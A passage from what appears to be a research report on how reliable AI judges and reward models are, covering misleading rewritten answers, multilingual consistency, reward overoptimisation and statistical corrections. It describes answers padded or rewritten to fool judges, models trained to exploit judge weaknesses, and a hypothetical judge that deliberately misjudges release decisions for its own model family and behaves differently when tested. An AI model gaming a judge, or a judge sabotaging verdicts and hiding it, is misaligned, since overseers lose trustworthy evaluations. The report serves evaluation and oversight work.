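| GPT-4o | 51.1% | 11.0% | 22% | 39.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36.8% | 8.4% | 23% | 24.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.7% | 7.5% | 21% | 28.6 |

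The judges rank in the same order on JudgeBench and JudgeBench-Pro. Li and colleagues describe Claude Haiku 4.5 as strong on ordinary answers but fragile on misleading ones because it lost the most points. GPT-4o, Llama and GPT-4o-mini lost about the same share of their scores, but had started with lower scores. Haiku and Sonnet, however, were nearly equal on JudgeBench and far apart on JudgeBench-Pro, so testing only on JudgeBench would have missed a large difference between them.

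These drops overstate the effect of the rewriting. The benchmark contains only pairs that Qwen3-32B had already failed on, and some of them may have been hard before the rewriting. The 620 starting pairs also seem to include the 270 that Claude wrote, which are harder than the 350 in the ordinary benchmark.

Lai and colleagues' earlier experiments give a rough idea of the effect without this filter. Seven small judges, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, misjudged an average of 42.5% of the original pairs and 49.4% of the rewritten ones, a rise of only about 7 points. Even that may be slightly high, because the team kept only the features that had raised errors on these same pairs. But small judges that are already close to guessing have less accuracy to lose than strong ones.

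The rewriting also narrowed the differences between categories. The small judges had been most accurate on mathematics, where their error rate rose by 11.1 points, from 32% to 43%. In coding, knowledge and reasoning it rose by 5.5 to 6.8 points. Lai and colleagues conclude that easier subjects are more vulnerable, but the judges were close to guessing in the other three categories, which could also explain the smaller increases there. A judge that does well on ordinary answers in a category may not stay reliable when someone writes answers to fool it.

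### When the answers are in another language

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested whether judges give the same verdict on the same answer in different languages. They used five judges, five tasks and 25 languages, with English instructions that named the language of the answer. They measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, treating each language as a rater. They report an average of about 0.3, but the values in their results average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for scores from 1 to 5.

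These figures are low partly because of the study's design. Fu and Liu had the judges assess only correct reference answers, to keep the content identical in every language. The right verdict was therefore always "correct", and such lopsided labels lower kappa. The table shows GPT-4o's yes-or-no verdicts. Its last column, calculated from the other two, gives the chance that two language versions of an answer received the same verdict.

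| Task | Answers marked correct | Fleiss' kappa | Same verdict in two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 92% | 0.37 | 91% |
| Mathematics word problems | 85% | 0.24 | 80% |
| Translation | 86% | 0.17 | 80% |
| Dialogue | 80% | 0.37 | 80% |
| Summaries | 66% | 0.54 | 79% |

GPT-4o had its highest kappa across languages on summaries, but its verdicts also changed most often between languages on that task. The mismatch between kappa and raw agreement is even clearer for GPT-3.5. On questions about a passage, it marked 97.7% of the answers correct and gave the same verdict in two languages about 96% of the time, yet its kappa was only 0.14.

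Changing only the language changed GPT-4o's verdict on about one in five correct mathematics answers. Agreement with the English verdicts was usually better for European languages than for languages with little training data. On mathematics, one judge's verdicts in Telugu agreed with its English ones no more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.002). The test contained no wrong answers, so it can't show whether a judge passes more wrong answers in Telugu than in English.

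Larger models were not reliably more consistent, and neither was Aya Expanse, a model trained specifically for many languages. Asking GPT-4o to explain its scores improved consistency slightly. Fu and Liu recommend a majority vote of three downloadable models, but they compare the vote with the least consistent of the three. On yes-or-no verdicts, the vote was more consistent than the best single model on only two of the five tasks.

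*When Languages Disagree* (2026) measured a judge's accuracy and its consistency across languages on six multilingual datasets with known answers. Before the researchers tried to improve it, the judge was right 49% to 74% of the time, with kappas between languages of 0.20 to 0.55. Higher consistency often did not mean higher accuracy. The judge was most consistent on exam questions, where it was right only 56% of the time, and most accurate on story endings, where its kappa was 0.24. Voting across languages raised accuracy by about a point on four datasets but lowered it by 10 and 17 points on the other two.

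The subject also affects how much a judge's verdict depends on language. Vishnubhotla and colleagues translated the same answers into five other languages with Google Translate. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same verdict on safety in two languages 94% of the time for requests about violence and other overt harms, but only 80% of the time for advice on matters such as finance. Translation errors may explain some of the changes.

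Reference answers seem to help in other languages too. In a six-language study reviewed in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), the best judge had a kappa of 0.69 to 0.75 with a reference answer and 0.63 to 0.68 without one. Separate judges trained for each language also did better than one judge trained on all six.

### When developers select or train answers to please the judge

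A benchmark tests a judge on answers written without regard to that judge. Developers often use judges in ways that break this condition. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers and the developer keeps the one the judge scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the developer trains the model to write answers that the judge scores higher.

Choosing answers by a judge's score favours those that the judge overrates. Suppose the score is the answer's true quality plus a random error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. If a developer keeps the highest-scoring of 16 answers, its score will be about 2.5 units above average, where a unit is the standard deviation of true quality. Only half of that gain is a real improvement in quality, and the rest is the judge's error.

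Malik and colleagues measured how well scores on RewardBench 2 predict the results of best-of-N selection. They had an 8-billion-parameter model write 16 answers to each prompt from seven other benchmarks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. Each of 113 reward models then selected the best answer. The correlation between a reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 and the quality of the answers it selected was 0.87. Scores in the factuality domain were the best predictor, and scores in the mathematics domain predicted results on both mathematics and code especially well.

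This is good evidence that benchmark scores carry over to this use, but it has limits. The 113 reward models ranged from weak to strong, and a high correlation is easier to reach across that range than among a few good models. Selecting from 16 answers puts much less optimization pressure on the judge than training against it does. The study also tested reward models rather than prompted judges.

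RewardBench 2 scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning less well. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter model, then averaged its scores on nine tests. The model averaged 54.1 before this training, and a simpler training method that uses the same kind of preference data had raised it to 60.3. Reward models with low RewardBench 2 scores tended to give worse results, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similar results, at around 60.

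The match between the reward model and the model being trained mattered more. When the reward model came from a different model family, or had learned from a different kind of prompt, the results were much worse, even if it had a top score on RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of using the high scorer directly.

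The study wasn't designed to show how a judge's accuracy changes as training continues. Malik and colleagues reported the best version saved during each training run, so a later decline wouldn't appear in their results. They also used a penalty that kept the model from moving too far from its starting point. Without such limits, a model can learn to produce answers whose scores keep rising while their real quality falls, a problem researchers call reward overoptimisation.

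Lai and colleagues showed how this could happen by rewriting the wrong answers in RewardBench to about twice their original length. The error rate rose from 24.9% to 58.5% for a small Llama judge and from 34.7% to 65.7% for a small Mistral judge. When they cut the answers back to roughly their original length, the error rates fell to 24.6% and 29.9%. A model trained with either judge could earn higher scores by writing more, and the judge would become less accurate on that model's answers even though the judge had not changed.

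Stronger judges such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 resist this trick better, but training can turn up weaknesses that no one thought to test for. A developer who trains against a judge therefore needs to keep checking samples of the new answers against a source of truth not used in the training.

### When the judge or the benchmark changes

The same model can score very differently in two studies. On the same 350 JudgeBench pairs, Tan and colleagues measured a two-order accuracy of 50.0% for GPT-4o-mini, while Li and colleagues measured 35.7%. Tan and colleagues had the judge write its own answer before comparing the candidates, while Li and colleagues asked only for a short reason and a verdict. The difference in prompts probably explains most of the gap, although the two teams may also have used different versions of the model.

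Some studies let readers rule out the second explanation by giving the exact model version. Malik and colleagues and Fu and Liu, for example, both specify the version of GPT-4o dated 6 August 2024. A provider that offers a model only under an undated name can replace the model without changing the name, and a developer may notice only when verdicts start to change. Li and colleagues call their results a snapshot and advise retesting judges whenever a provider updates them.

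The simplest check is to run the judge regularly on a fixed set of labelled answers. The set needs to be fairly large, because two separate samples of 100 answers will often miss a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%, while two samples of 1,000 will almost certainly show it. Using the same answers each time makes the comparison more precise, because every changed verdict is visible.

Published results by category also lag behind new models. The main results for JudgeBench and RewardBench 2 only cover models up to the first half of 2025. Norman and colleagues tested newer judges, but not by category. Li and colleagues report some newer scores for knowledge and reasoning on JudgeBench, averaged over both answer orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.8% on knowledge and 93.5% on reasoning, so knowledge was its weaker category, as it was for o3-mini. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was weaker on reasoning, with 78.8%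 on knowledge and 74.5% on reasoning, so a developer can't assume that a new model will have the same weak category as an older one.

Test items can also leak into training data. Malik and colleagues took about 70% of the prompts for RewardBench 2 from unpublished conversations between users and chatbots, and checked that none of the prompts overlapped with 20 widely used tests. Scores on the old and new benchmarks matched less closely for other developers' reward models than for the ones they trained themselves, which may mean that some developers had tuned their models to the first benchmark. RewardBench 2 has been public since 2025, so newer models may have trained on its prompts.

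JudgeBench also includes pairs whose two answers may be equally good, which can make leakage easier to spot. Lai and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B check 610 of the pairs, and it found the answers equivalent in 40 of them. If it was right, a judge can only guess on those 40, so even a perfect judge that saw each pair in one order would score only about 97%. Gemini 3.1 Pro has already reached 96.4%. A future judge that scored 100% would probably have seen the labels.

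### When a judge errs on purpose

All of these studies measure mistakes, so they are much less informative about a judge that gives wrong verdicts deliberately, for example because training or tampering has taught it to favour certain answers. Such a judge could score highly because its wrong verdicts would be concentrated in a few cases. Suppose a company uses a judge on 10,000 comparisons, and 100 of them decide whether to release a new model from the judge's own family. If the judge gave the wrong verdict on all 100 and was otherwise perfect, it would still be 99% accurate. It would score 100% on a benchmark without such comparisons. Even a benchmark that included them might not reveal the problem, because a judge might behave differently if it could tell that it was being tested.

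Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers or those of related models, is the best-studied bias that depends on who wrote the answer. It can arise without intent, for example if a judge rates its own style highly. JudgeBench can't detect it because the same model wrote both answers in every pair, so a judge with strong self-preference could score as well as one without it.

In one of two tests for self-preference, Li and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o had an advantage as a judge because it had written the wrong answers in their benchmark. It ranked sixth of seven, and they conclude that it had no advantage. But the low rank doesn't rule out self-preference. A judge that preferred its own writing would have tended to pick those wrong answers, at least where the correct answer came straight from a dataset, and so would have scored lower.

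The second check is more informative. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o both assessed 26 explanations that two other Claude models had given for their verdicts. Sonnet accepted 50% of them, GPT-4o 69% and a human annotator 73%, so Sonnet was the strictest of the three even though it was assessing models from its own family. The sample is small, and the annotator could see Sonnet's assessments. The test covers only explanations, so a judge that was strict about related models' explanations could still prefer their answers.

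## What do the results imply for sorting tasks between AI judges and people?

Published scores partly carry over to new tasks, so a developer can use them only for a first guess about whether a judge will work on a particular task. A few hundred labelled cases from that task can confirm or overturn the guess.

### Three views on sorting

The simplest approach is to sort by category, for example by letting judges detect refusals and grade final answers while people assess medical advice. This takes no extra work, and the best argument for it is that the task often matters more than the choice of judge. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 models could stand in for human annotators on 20 datasets. Every model could do so on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none could on four other datasets, including ones on persuasion and hate speech.

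It is hard to know in advance which tasks are alike. Human labellers agreed with each other at 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha for the restaurant reviews and at 0.90 for a dataset on loneliness, yet no judge could replace any of the loneliness labellers. Sorting by category would have more support if judges' results on some tasks in a category predicted their results on others. JudgeBench can't show this, because each of its categories comes from a single set of questions.

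Sorting tasks by the kind of error the judge must catch may work better than sorting them by subject. Among the seven judges that Li and colleagues tested, those that were better at noticing fabrications tended to be worse at noticing omissions (rank correlation −0.86). A developer who worries about missing warnings therefore shouldn't choose a judge by its overall accuracy.

A stricter approach is to rely only on tests of the specific task. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested models on photographs of skin lesions. All of the models were good enough to replace an annotator on questions about colour, but they struggled with shape, such as whether a lesion was asymmetrical. Grouping these questions under "medical images" would have hidden that difference.

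Dev and colleagues found that a judge's stability on one task didn't carry over to others either. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores varied most from test to test on student essays and least on HarmBench, while Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the opposite pattern. With ten items per test, some of this could be chance.

The drawback of testing every task is that a developer has to repeat the test for each new task and after each model update. The extra work would be worthwhile if similar tasks regularly gave opposite results, but if they rarely did, most tests would only confirm what the developer could have guessed from the category.

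Developers can also sort tasks by use, letting judges rank systems but never decide single cases. The argument is that errors on individual answers can cancel out in an average, as they did for Google's proof grader. In Dev and colleagues' essay test, four judges' marks correlated at 0.90 to 0.96 with the expected marks, although their average rate of exact matches was at most 53%. The two results probably cover different items, because GPT-4o's average error was 0.23 marks, and a judge that gets half of its whole-number marks wrong would have an average error of at least 0.5.

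But judges rank systems reliably only if they make similar errors on each one. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), two judges graded biology answers by Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was about 5 points more accurate, yet both judges put Qwen ahead by about 12 points. Sorting tasks by use would have more support if judges' error rates were equal across systems on many tasks, but on code, judges were much more accurate on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's programs than on Gemini 2.5 Pro's. A ban on single verdicts would also exclude some that judges get right about 99% of the time, such as whether an answer matches a reference.

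Category results are good enough for choosing where to start, but whether to rely on a judge should depend on how it performs in a test of the specific task. That test has to measure the errors that matter for the intended use.

### A first sort

The table applies this to the kinds of judgment researchers have tested. It assumes a strong recent judge that the developer hasn't yet tested on the task.

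| Kind of judgment | Who should decide | Reason | Weakest point of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model plainly refuse? | Judge alone | Judges agree with people about as often as two people agree | Most samples contain many refusals, and a judge's flags become less reliable when refusals are rare |
| Which chat answers do people prefer on average? | Judge alone | On MT-Bench, judges match individual people about as often as people match each other | The answers come from six 2023 models of very different quality |
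| Does a final answer match a known one? | Judge with a reference answer | A judge agreed with people on 98.9% of olympiad answers | The researchers had reworded some problems to make the answers short and clear |
| Is a proof correct? | Judge with a reference solution, plus a person who checks accepted proofs | Judges agree with experts on 84–88% of pass-or-fail decisions, but GPT-5 accepted 7 of 48 wrong proofs | The 48 proofs cover only two problems |
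| Does code give the right output? | Program | The best judge picked the working program from a pair 82% of the time | Test suites contain errors of their own |
| Does a text meet an exact constraint, such as a forbidden letter? | Program | All eight prompted judges in RewardBench 2 did worst on these | A judge that can run code might do much better |
| Does an answer meet a requirement on tone or content? | Judge, plus a second reader for disputed cases | The best judges reach about 85% balanced accuracy on disputed requirements | Models set the labels for the disputed cases, and matched people on only 85% of them |
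| Did a coding agent do something it shouldn't? | Program where possible, otherwise a person | Three judges all missed the one environment violation that people found | One violation is too few to measure a miss rate |
| Does an answer leave out a condition it needs? | Judge, plus a person who looks for omissions | Seven judges scored 33–57% on hard pairs, where guessing scores 50% | There were only 30 such pairs, and a model had planted the omissions |
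| Is a borderline answer harmful? | People | Four specialised judges scored 53–57%, where guessing scores 50% | The study tested no general-purpose frontier model |
| Is it safe to give this advice? | People, who can then write a policy for the judge | Six judges agreed no more often than chance | The question didn't define "safe" |
| Which code edit would a developer choose? | People who know the project | The best judges match the developer about 53% of the time | The figure for people comes from 30 examples |
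| Is a medical answer safe? | People with medical training | Six models' agreement with human raters was close to chance | The models date from 2024 or earlier and often gave no usable rating |

Giving a decision to people doesn't guarantee a reliable answer. On code edits, the annotators' majority view matched the developer's choice only two times in three. The table also doesn't show how serious a mistake would be. A team might let an AI judge grade proofs alone when comparing two versions of a model during development, but it should have a mathematician check a proof before publishing it.

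### Testing whether a judge can replace an annotator

Where people's judgment is the only standard, a developer can test whether the judge does as well as one more person would. Calderon and colleagues' alternative annotator test does this with at least three people and 50 to 100 randomly chosen items:

1. Each person labels the items, and so does the judge.
2. The developer sets one person aside and checks, item by item, whether the judge or that person agrees better with the remaining people. A tie counts for both.
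3. A statistical test checks whether the judge's share of items is clearly higher than the person's share minus a margin. The margin reflects the savings from using a judge. Calderon and colleagues use 20 points for experts, 15 for skilled annotators and 10 for crowd workers.
4. The developer repeats this for every person, with a correction for running several tests.
5. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of the people.

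The choice of margin can decide whether a judge passes. Suppose that, on 100 items, the judge does at least as well as one annotator on 85, and the annotator does at least as well as the judge on 90. The judge passes with the expert margin (p ≈ 0.002) but fails with the crowd-worker margin (p ≈ 0.16). The test is therefore more lenient when the annotators are experts, which a developer might not want in medicine or law.

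Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. On every dataset except MT-Bench, at least one model passed. On MT-Bench, the best model failed at every sample size they tried. No model passed on summaries until the prompt included four labelled examples. The models did well at judging a summary's coherence and relevance but failed on its consistency and fluency, so the test should cover each quality separately.

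The alternative annotator test is hard to apply when each person labels only a few items, as crowd workers often do. Omar and colleagues' version avoids this problem by repeatedly drawing a random sample of items and three human labels for each, replacing one of the three with the judge's label, and measuring how much agreement changes. By default, the judge passes if disagreement rises by clearly less than 10%. If people agree at an alpha of 0.60, for example, alpha must stay above 0.56 after the replacement.

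With a prompt that asked for reasoning, judges passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. They passed in 95 when each judge used its best prompt, but choosing the prompt on the same items favours the judge. Omar and colleagues checked the test against known answers on a set of images. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

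About 100 items were often enough. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when agreement between people is below 0.2, and in their simulations a judge that answered at random could pass when agreement was below 0.1. Passing shows only that the judge is about as good as one more person from the same group, so it can't reveal mistakes the whole group makes.

### Five checks that need no new labels

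Before paying for labels, a developer can reject weak judges with public benchmarks. Norman and colleagues recommend five checks based on their comparison of 21 judges:

1. Report Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha beside raw agreement, and treat it as the main result.
2. Show every pair in both orders and measure position bias.
3. Run the judge at least three times at temperature 0, with stored responses switched off, and measure how often it repeats its verdicts.
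4. Test it on at least two benchmarks, one with preference labels and one with correct answers.
5. If its test-retest reliability is above 0.95, confirm that its position bias is below 0.10 before calling it reliable.

The protocol sets no minimum kappa, and a judge can pass every check without being tested on the developer's task. Some unstable judges also pass the limit on position bias. GPT-4o-mini, for example, had a position bias of only 0.047 on MT-Bench but often reversed its verdicts on JudgeBench. Developers should therefore also measure how often a judge reverses its verdicts (the flip rate), preferably on their own material, because the rate rises on harder questions. The median flip rate across 16 judges was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, which is harder.

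### Choosing which cases to label

Expert labels are expensive, so it helps to choose a sample that represents the whole set well. *Metric Match* (Unell, Dullerud and colleagues, 2026) uses other models to choose it. The judge and several other models first score every item, and the developer calculates how well the judge agrees with the other models. A program then draws 20 random samples, each as large as the labeling budget allows, and keeps the one where this agreement is closest to its value for the whole set. People label only that sample.

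The tests included summaries and medical text. The method estimated a judge's agreement with people more accurately than random sampling did in 84% of comparisons, and its average error was 18.7% smaller. It needed about a third fewer labels for the same accuracy. The gain was smaller for deciding only whether a judge was good enough to use, where the method beat random sampling in 65% of comparisons.

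The method works only if the other models disagree with the judge on roughly the same items as people do. If all the models make the same mistake, the chosen sample may not reveal it. Unell and colleagues also accept some bias in exchange for a smaller average error, so calculations that assume a random sample, including the next one, don't apply to their method.

### How many labelled cases are enough?

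Suppose people check 59 randomly chosen verdicts and find no errors. If the judge's true error rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no errors would be

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

If people check 59 randomly chosen cases and find no errors by the AI judge, the developer can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 5%. If the error rate were 5% or higher, the chance of finding no errors would be less than 5%. The same conclusion takes 93 cases if people find one error and 124 if they find two. Showing that the error rate is below 1% takes 299 cases without an error.

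A good judge can easily fail this test. One with a true error rate of 1% has about a 45% chance of making at least one mistake in 59 cases. A developer who rewrites the prompt after seeing a mistake needs new cases for the next test, because the new prompt may fix only the errors that people have already found.

The 59 cases must also match the error that matters. To show that the judge passes fewer than 5% of wrong answers, the developer needs 59 wrong answers, and if one answer in ten is wrong, finding them takes about 590 labels. Checking 59 answers that the judge accepted takes only 59 labels. If all of them are right, probably fewer than 5% of accepted answers are wrong. This holds only while the share of right answers stays about the same, as the earlier example with scarce correct proofs showed.

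### Correcting a pass rate

A developer who only wants to know how many answers are right can use an imperfect judge and correct for its errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

This rearranges the earlier formula for a judge's measured pass rate, p, to give the true share of right answers, θ. The judge's sensitivity, q₁, is one minus its false rejection rate, and its specificity, q₀, is one minus its false acceptance rate. The developer estimates both from labelled cases.

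Suppose the judge passes 70% of answers and its sensitivity is 0.9. If its specificity is 0.8, the true share of correct answers is (0.7 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.5 / 0.7, or 71%. If its specificity is 0.6, the true share is 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%. The same pass rate can therefore correspond to different true shares, depending on how often the judge accepts wrong answers.

The corrected figure is uncertain because the error rates are estimates too. If the judge grades n answers and people have labelled m₁ right answers and m₀ wrong ones, the standard error is approximately

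√[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Lee and colleagues add small adjustments for small samples. With 1,000 judged answers and 100 labelled answers of each kind, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points in the first case and 12 in the second. If people had graded 200 randomly chosen answers instead, the margin would have been 6 or 7 points, so using the judge did not make the estimate more precise.

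Lee and colleagues calculated that a judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers helps only if its accuracy exceeds about 85%. At 90%, it helps only if between 17% and 83% of the answers are right. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the much smaller GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough.

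### Why each category needs its own correction

Suppose the judge passes 70% of answers in both mathematics and biology, with a sensitivity of 0.9 in both. Its specificity is 0.8 in mathematics and 0.6 in biology, so the true shares of correct answers are 71% and 60%. If the developer pools the labels, with equal numbers of wrong answers from each subject, the specificity is 0.7 and the corrected share is 67% for both, which hides the 11-point difference. In mathematics, the pooled correction is also less accurate than no correction, since it gives a share about 5 points too low, while the raw pass rate is only about 1 point too low.

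Lee and colleagues' formula remains valid if the share of right answers changes, but it assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. For a correction pooled across categories, that assumption fails when the mix of categories changes, even if the judge behaves the same way within each category.

Fiedler shows that the error rates also differ between the models being graded. He measured judge quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, where 0 means the verdicts carry no information and 1 means they are perfect. The correction divides by this number. The last three columns give Gemma 3's estimated lead over Qwen 2.5, in percentage points. The true lead was 0.3 points in mathematics and 4.8 in biology.

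| Subject and judge | Judge quality on Gemma 3 / Qwen 2.5 | Raw verdicts | One correction for both models | PPI++, with labels for each model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.40 / 0.52 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 / 0.67 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 / 0.38 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 / 0.53 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |

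Using one correction for both models made every estimate worse than the raw verdicts, even in mathematics, where the difference in judge quality between the two models was within the margin of error. PPI++ starts from the share of right answers in the labelled sample and adjusts it using the judge's other verdicts, giving them less weight when the judge is poor. Its estimates were accurate in mathematics. In biology, they correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead by about 9 or 10 points.

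Applying the original formula to each model separately didn't make the biology comparison reliable. With Mistral Large as the judge, the 95% confidence interval for Gemma's lead ran from −64 to +53 points. A judge quality of 0.09 multiplies any error in the estimates by about 11, so people should grade such answers directly.

Correcting for each category and model separately can be expensive. Five categories and three models make 15 combinations, so 200 labels for each would total 3,000. A developer with a smaller budget could compare fewer models, or have people grade a random sample of answers in the categories where the judge is weakest.

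### Passing uncertain cases to people

When every answer needs its own verdict, the judge can decide the clear cases and pass the others to people. To do this, the developer needs a way to tell when the judge is uncertain. In pairwise judging, the simplest sign is a verdict that changes when the order of the two answers is reversed.

In Norman and colleagues' figures for GPT-4o-mini on JudgeBench, the model gave the same verdict in both orders on 62% of pairs, and it was right on about 78% of those. If people judged all the other pairs correctly, the combined accuracy would be about 87%, compared with 68% for the model alone. But people would have to judge more than a third of the pairs, and the model would still be wrong on more than a fifth of the pairs it kept.

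For single answers, the developer can run several judges and have people decide whenever the judges disagree. This misses the errors that judges share, such as the wrong olympiad proofs that all three of Grayzel's cheap judges passed. The probability that a model assigns to its own verdict might also help identify answers that people should check, but Norman and colleagues couldn't test this because most providers don't disclose it.

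People should therefore also check a random sample of the cases that the judge decided alone. If they check 59 of these in a category and find no errors, the developer can be 95% confident that the judge is wrong on fewer than 5% of the cases it decides alone in that category.
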